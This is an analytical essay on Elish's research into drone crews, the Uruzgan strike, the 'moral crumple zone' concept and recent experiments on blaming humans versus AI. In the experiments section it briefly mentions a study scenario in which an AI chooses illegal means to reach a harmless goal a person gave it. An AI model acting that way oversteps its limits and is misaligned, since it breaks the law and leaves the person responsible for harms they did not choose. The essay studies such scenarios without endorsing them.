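Elish compares the Uruzgan file with a study by Tim Cullen, an officer and fighter pilot who respected the crews and wanted others to respect them too. Cullen observed Reaper crews at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico for his MIT doctoral dissertation, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft* (2011), which Elish also uses as a source on crew training. According to Gregory's *Predatory networks*, Cullen interviewed nearly a hundred people, about half of them pilots and a quarter sensor operators. Elish finds the crews in the dissertation earnest and very serious about their jobs.

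Cullen shows how much the designers had left for these people to do. The manufacturer, General Atomics, built the ground control station to stand alone and gave crews no way to hold a two-way conversation with other teams. In the 1990s the Predator's crew could not send or receive classified information from inside the station. They depended on planners in a tent outside, and the two groups talked through the tent flaps or by telephone. Cullen calls the crew of that period "a passive source of data". Later crews and their commanders brought in voice links and chat rooms, and one commander built relationships with particular units in Afghanistan. Crews also learned to ask soldiers and analysts elsewhere what the shapes on their screens were, which they called "building a picture". They often couldn't identify the shapes themselves, even on scripted training flights.

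Elish thinks that the disaster and the training study support the same conclusion: drone video becomes military intelligence only after people have interpreted it, argued over it and passed it along. The two sources do agree on this, and their agreement is some evidence for it because McHale was looking for failure and Cullen for skill. Neither source describes an ordinary mission, and they date from 2009 and 2010, so they can't establish how well the system usually worked. They also don't equally support Elish's further claim that drone operations are imprecise, since a reader of Cullen alone might conclude that well-trained crews overcome the limits of the video.

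Read together, however, the sources suggest that the crew's active role contributed to the strike, which Elish does not quite say. Cullen's crews were proud that they no longer merely supplied data but assessed threats and influenced decisions, as the Uruzgan crew did. If the Uruzgan crew had only supplied data, they would have passed along "child" and "too far away to be flanking" as the screeners typed them. Their loyalty to the troops also inclined them to treat the vehicles as a threat. The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible attack was the "most conservative call", because it kept "our guys on the ground safe".

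### If machines can do the work

In her chapter, Elish argues that the machines of her day could not make these judgments without people. She also argues that officials and journalists hide the human work that makes a system function when they call it autonomous or unmanned.

Elish's judgment of what machines can do is from 2017 and 2018 and is out of date. Automatic takeoff and landing can now replace the launch crew, and the Air Force's 2009 forecast that artificial intelligence would detect targets no longer looks like just a promise. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald 2025) describes how Israel has used AI to generate targets for its bombing of Gaza. AI in general has also advanced a great deal since 2018, so Elish's work is no longer good evidence that software can't interpret a video feed.

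An army's use of such software does not show that the software picks the right people. Fitzgerald doubts that it does, but some of his evidence is old. He cites a leaked Pentagon report on American drone strikes, published in 2015. According to the report, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. Analysts had helped to find those targets by tracking cellphones. The report therefore illustrates the risk of identifying a person by a phone, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current AI.

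Elish's claim about hidden work holds up better. The phone tracking involved people like Daniel Hale, an intelligence analyst in Afghanistan who later went to prison for leaking documents about the program. The Israeli system also involved analysts, one of whom compared the work to a factory and said that they worked quickly and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. These people still had a part in the killing, but they had little time to study any one target. Fitzgerald therefore speaks of "illusions of human oversight". This complicates Elish's aim of bringing the people back into view so that someone can answer for what happened. If an analyst has only moments to approve what software proposes, pointing to the analyst may identify a convenient person to blame, a problem Elish addresses with her idea of the moral crumple zone.

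Someone who favors automation could also reasonably use the Uruzgan case against Elish. Software would not have been influenced by a wish to fire a missile or by irritation with the screeners. A program that recognized a child might have reported this to the controller unchanged, and better recognition might have saved lives that morning. But the ground commander was also acting on radio intercepts and a fear of encirclement, under a loose definition of "imminent", and without the advice of the lawyer in Kandahar. The controller had already decided that a twelve-year-old could be a fighter. People would have had to write a program's instructions on all of these matters.

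How far Elish's claim about hidden work holds therefore depends on how strongly she means it. In the Uruzgan file she shows people deciding, minute by minute, what a blurred figure is. If software takes over that task, the hidden work moves to the people who choose its categories, set the level of certainty it needs, maintain it and decide whether anyone has time to object. They remain responsible for those choices. But people also design and lay land mines, so knowing that humans were involved with a weapon does not by itself tell an investigator where a judgment went wrong.

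## Credit, blame and the moral crumple zone

Elish's idea of responsibility includes credit as well as blame. In the third chapter of her dissertation, she describes responsible people as those whom others recognize as having done something, "in the form of guilt, shame, praise, or pride". By this definition, an institution can go wrong by blaming people for what they couldn't control or by giving them no credit for what they did. When Elish began her fieldwork in 2010, drone pilots complained mainly about not getting enough credit.

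### The medal and the missing career

In 2010 a commander at Creech unsuccessfully nominated some of his airmen for the Distinguished Flying Cross. In February 2013 Leon Panetta, the outgoing defense secretary, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for people whose work had directly affected combat without putting them in physical danger. The Veterans of Foreign Wars objected that it would rank above the Bronze Star, awarded for bravery under fire, and the Purple Heart, awarded to those wounded or killed. Military blogs shared a picture of a game controller hanging from a ribbon, and people called the award the "Nintendo medal". Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, withdrew it within months. Drone pilots instead became eligible for existing medals with a small attachment, which the Defense Department later changed to a letter R for "remote".

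Elish takes the dispute as an example of how the military's formal signs of responsibility were unavailable to drone pilots. But the veterans' objection was narrower: they said that good work should not outrank the risk of death. They didn't deny that the pilots had acted, or give the credit to the aircraft.

An older case, which Elish takes from the historian David Mindell, supports her argument better. In the American Civil War, the crew of the USS *Monitor* fought behind eight inches of iron. The novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne complained that heroism would hardly matter once armor hid the hero from the world, and the ship's paymaster wrote to his wife that there was "not danger enough to give us glory". Drone pilots lack both the visibility that concerned Hawthorne and the danger that the paymaster thought glory required.

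The lack of a career track probably did more practical harm than the lack of a medal. Air Force officers have to keep earning promotion or leave, and they advance along official career tracks. The Air Force did not create one for drone pilots until 2011, ten years after the first remote split operations. Before that, it transferred pilots from other aircraft, many against their will, and officers described some of those transferred to Elish as "the dregs". Fighter pilots sometimes had to shoot down a Predator that had lost its satellite link, and they painted its silhouette on their jets as if it had been an enemy plane.

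Drone pilots answered that they made "a real difference". One squadron commander, whom Elish calls Colonel Weston, had found little to do when he patrolled no-fly zones in a fighter. He said that his drone pilots were "saving lives on the ground every day". Sensor operators reportedly saw assignment to drones as a good career move, so the loss of status mostly affected pilots and came from the comparison with fighter pilots.

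### Making the donuts

Weston's pilots jokingly called flying drone missions "making the donuts", after an old Dunkin' Donuts commercial in which a tired man gets up day after day, says that it's time to make the donuts, and eventually meets himself coming home.

Elish finds that the officers could not resolve a contradiction between describing their work as a calling and doing it under the daily conditions of shift work. Even the choice of mission could be economic. Leaders at a base she calls Davis sought out the unpopular Reaper mission because they worried that the government would close the base. Their commander told her that he "wanted to keep the doors open".

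The resemblance to civilian employment is clearest in the Air National Guard, the part-time force that each state shares with the federal government. The Guard had one drone in early 2009 and 48 by the start of 2015. Guard members who fly missions on federal active duty earn the same base pay as full-time personnel, but they receive flight bonuses and allowances for housing and living costs only after thirty days. A Guard member whose service stops just short of thirty days therefore costs less, like a part-time employee whose hours stay below the threshold for benefits. In 2011 the head of the National Guard Bureau promoted the Guard as "an as-needed force" whose members cost about a third as much as active-duty troops. In 2016 the Air Force offered drone pilots $35,000 a year to stay, but Guard members were not eligible.

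Elish shows that the Air Force had a reason to keep service short. She reports that Weston and another pilot felt the Guard was being exploited, but she doesn't count how often service ended before the thirtieth day.

Rauch and Ansari, in *Drone Pilots*, found a moral strain that Elish's officers seldom expressed. The drone personnel they studied felt close to people who were far away, lost the boundary between work and home, and worked under changed legal and moral rules. They were torn about whether the work was right. Some of Elish's officers doubted American foreign policy, but all believed they were protecting the country. Different methods may explain much of this contrast, since Rauch and Ansari drew on personal diaries, while Elish mostly interviewed officers, who had careers to protect. Rauch and Ansari also argue that changes in tasks, roles and status do not fully explain how workers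 respond to a technology like this, because it involves their moral values. Their study fills a gap in Elish's chapter, which is strongest on status.

### Two projects that grew up together

During the same years, Elish was also studying blame in connection with a different kind of aircraft. In May 2015 she and Tim Hwang published *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a working paper on autopilots and legal accountability. The following February, the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (2016) featured her new paper for We Robot, a conference on robots and the law. Elish (2016) posted a first version of *Moral Crumple Zones* online that April. "Remote Split" followed in 2017 and her dissertation in 2018. *Engaging Science, Technology, and Society* published the journal version of *Moral Crumple Zones* the next year (Elish, 2019).

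In the journal article, Elish writes that she is building on the autopilot work. She doesn't say that the drone research produced the concept, and she doesn't discuss any drone cases or list "Remote Split" or the dissertation among her references.

The drone research and the papers on blame also have smaller connections. A section of the dissertation's second chapter is titled "Praise the machine". In *(Dis)Placed Workers*, her 2018 paper on drone pilots, Elish cites the autopilot study when she says that new machines can lead people to credit the wrong agent. She relies on Mindell's work in both projects. She had finished her full-time fieldwork by the end of 2014, before any of the papers on blame appeared, so the drone research may well have influenced them. But the record shows only that the two projects developed side by side and shared a question.

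"Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!", the title of the autopilot paper, only partly fits the drone pilots. Planners praised machines, and investigators punished humans after Uruzgan. But the pilots lost their medal because they had not been in physical danger, not because anyone credited the Predator instead.

### What a moral crumple zone is

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the person nearest to an automated system protects the technology by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. A moral crumple zone exists when people assign responsibility for an action to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". This can happen without anyone intending it. Elish distinguishes it from ordinary scapegoating because it results from how a system divides control and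 responsibility, and because the technology appears faultless.

One of Elish's two main cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. In an A330, the pilots' controls send commands to a computer, which moves the plane's control surfaces. In normal operation, the computer overrides any command that would cause a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.

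While the plane was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to France, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot disconnected and the computer stopped protecting against a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up. When a stall warning sounded, he should have pushed the nose down, but he kept pulling up. His colleague tried to take over, but neither pilot could feel through his own control stick what the other was doing. The angle of the wings to the air, normally about 3 degrees, eventually reached 41. The computer then rejected the reading as invalid, and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

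French investigators attributed the crash to equipment, training and the crew's responses, but American news outlets opened their stories with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces the blame placed on pilots partly to how regulators divide the job. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the handover. If the autopilot disconnects as designed and the plane then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

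The case does not fit her definition neatly. Once the autopilot had disconnected, the pilots had more direct control than before, and Elish grants that they had enough information to recover. She argues that the system had left them unready to use it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots watch more than they fly, and research on automation has found that unused skills fade. The argument is persuasive, but it shifts attention from the last four minutes of the flight to years of design and training. "Limited control" then becomes a matter of degree, and Elish does not say how limited it must be before blame is misplaced.

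Elish doesn't expect to find moral crumple zones everywhere, and concludes that they are most likely to form right after a highly publicized accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, but the technicians who ran it did not take the blame. The accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Unlike the Therac-25, the automated systems in both of her main cases, Flight 447 and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, did what their designers had intended.

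In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road with her bicycle, which gave Elish a new example. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charging the safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misidentified the woman and that the car's own automatic braking had been off. Prosecutors still charged the driver with negligent homicide, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts. The driver had looked away from the road and may have been streaming a television show, so the blame had some basis. *Unsafe at any AUC* finds the same pattern in current AI, where companies keep a "human in the loop" and disclaim responsibility for the harm that follows.

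### How well Uruzgan fits

The Uruzgan strike resembles these cases in some ways. General McHale criticized the Predator crew most harshly, although he found other causes too. Elish reads his report as making the military's procedures look sound, much as a finding of pilot error makes an autopilot look sound.

But the drone crew had far more influence than someone in a moral crumple zone would have. They altered some of the screeners' reports and withheld others. They had been watching for hours, and no computer overrode them or left them to handle an emergency at the last moment. Blame was also spread more widely than in Elish's cases, since some senior officers were reprimanded too.

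The helicopter pilots are the hardest part of the case to reconcile with the moral crumple zone. They fired the missiles, relying only on what they heard over the radio. If blame fell on the nearest person with little control, it should have fallen on them, yet McHale did not name their actions among his four causes. Like the Air France pilots, the Predator crew were blamed within a larger failure, but they deserved more of the blame.

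The "monkey switch" was a proposed button that would have made a killing legally the CIA's. It resembles a moral crumple zone in one respect, because its designers would have put a person into the system to carry responsibility. However, that person would have supplied legal authority for a planned killing rather than taken the blame for an accident.

### Experiments on blame

Elish built her concept from a few famous accidents and their press coverage. Such cases can show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. Researchers have recently run several experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines in general.

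The best support comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility on a 100-point scale and gave the human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. In the first study, however, the human's share rose only from about 41 points to 48, so participants still put slightly more than half on the AI. The researchers also did not publicly register their predictions and analysis plans beforehand.

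In Elish's cases, people blame the operator because they think the machine is too good to have failed. Nyilasy and colleagues offer a different explanation for the bank studies, that people held the human responsible because they thought the AI had too little freedom to be responsible. If this explanation is right, people may shift blame back to AI as it comes to seem more independent.

Other results count against a general bias toward blaming humans. In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. The more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that chose illegal means to reach a harmless goal a person had given it. They assigned more of the causal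 responsibility to the AI than to the person, which is not quite the same as blaming it more.

These findings are compatible if people blame the wrongdoer when they know who it is and blame the human when they don't. That would fit Elish's view that crumple zones form soon after an accident, before investigators have established the facts. It would also mean that a prompt and thorough public investigation is a good defense against them. But none of these experiments tested this directly, and reading a short scenario is very different from following the news of a plane crash.

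A person's own sense of responsibility can differ from what others assign. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others, with no significant difference among those who had two, four or six. The study did not ask outsiders whom they blamed, but someone whose job is to approve a machine's only suggestion could still face public blame for an outcome that they do not feel was theirs.

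Courts add a further complication, because software cannot pay damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI and when they cannot. The study relates what it calls "blame leakage" to Elish's moral crumple zone. This tests her concern more closely than asking whether people are angry at a machine, since someone else has to bear the AI's share when jurors cannot assign it to the AI.

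### From pilots to other workers

Elish considers credit and blame together in *(Dis)Placed Workers*, a conference draft that she asked people not to cite without contacting her. Its account of drone operations largely matches her dissertation, which is the more reliable source. The draft adds a list of five things that AI and robots may disrupt in jobs that remain.

The list consists of agency (whom others see as acting), responsibility (which again includes praise), skill (what a worker has to know and whether anyone counts it as knowledge), control over the work (including surveillance), and identity. The dissertation has a good example of the last. Steve Fino, an Air Force officer and historian, told Elish that calling drone crews "pilots" had probably obscured problems that another name would have exposed. Some crew members felt they were no longer pilots at all, because a pilot is supposed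 to fly.

These categories are useful as questions to ask about a workplace. The answers may differ from those in the Air Force, since few employers have medals, ranks and a fighter-pilot tradition that a new machine could disrupt. At the end of the dissertation, Elish suggests looking at health care, law enforcement and social services. She examined health care in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, a 2018 study of machine learning in hospitals.

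An essay on AIhub argues that the crumple zone explains who absorbs the blame but misses an injustice to workers who constantly correct an AI system. Their expertise keeps the system reliable, but their corrections count as training data rather than professional judgment, and the system gets the credit. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 article, which is almost entirely about blame. It applies less to Elish's work as a whole, because she had already written a dissertation chapter about people who do skilled work without recognition. Her material also includes a clearer example than the pilots. The screener in Florida reported a child near the vehicles at Uruzgan, and a human crew dismissed her report.
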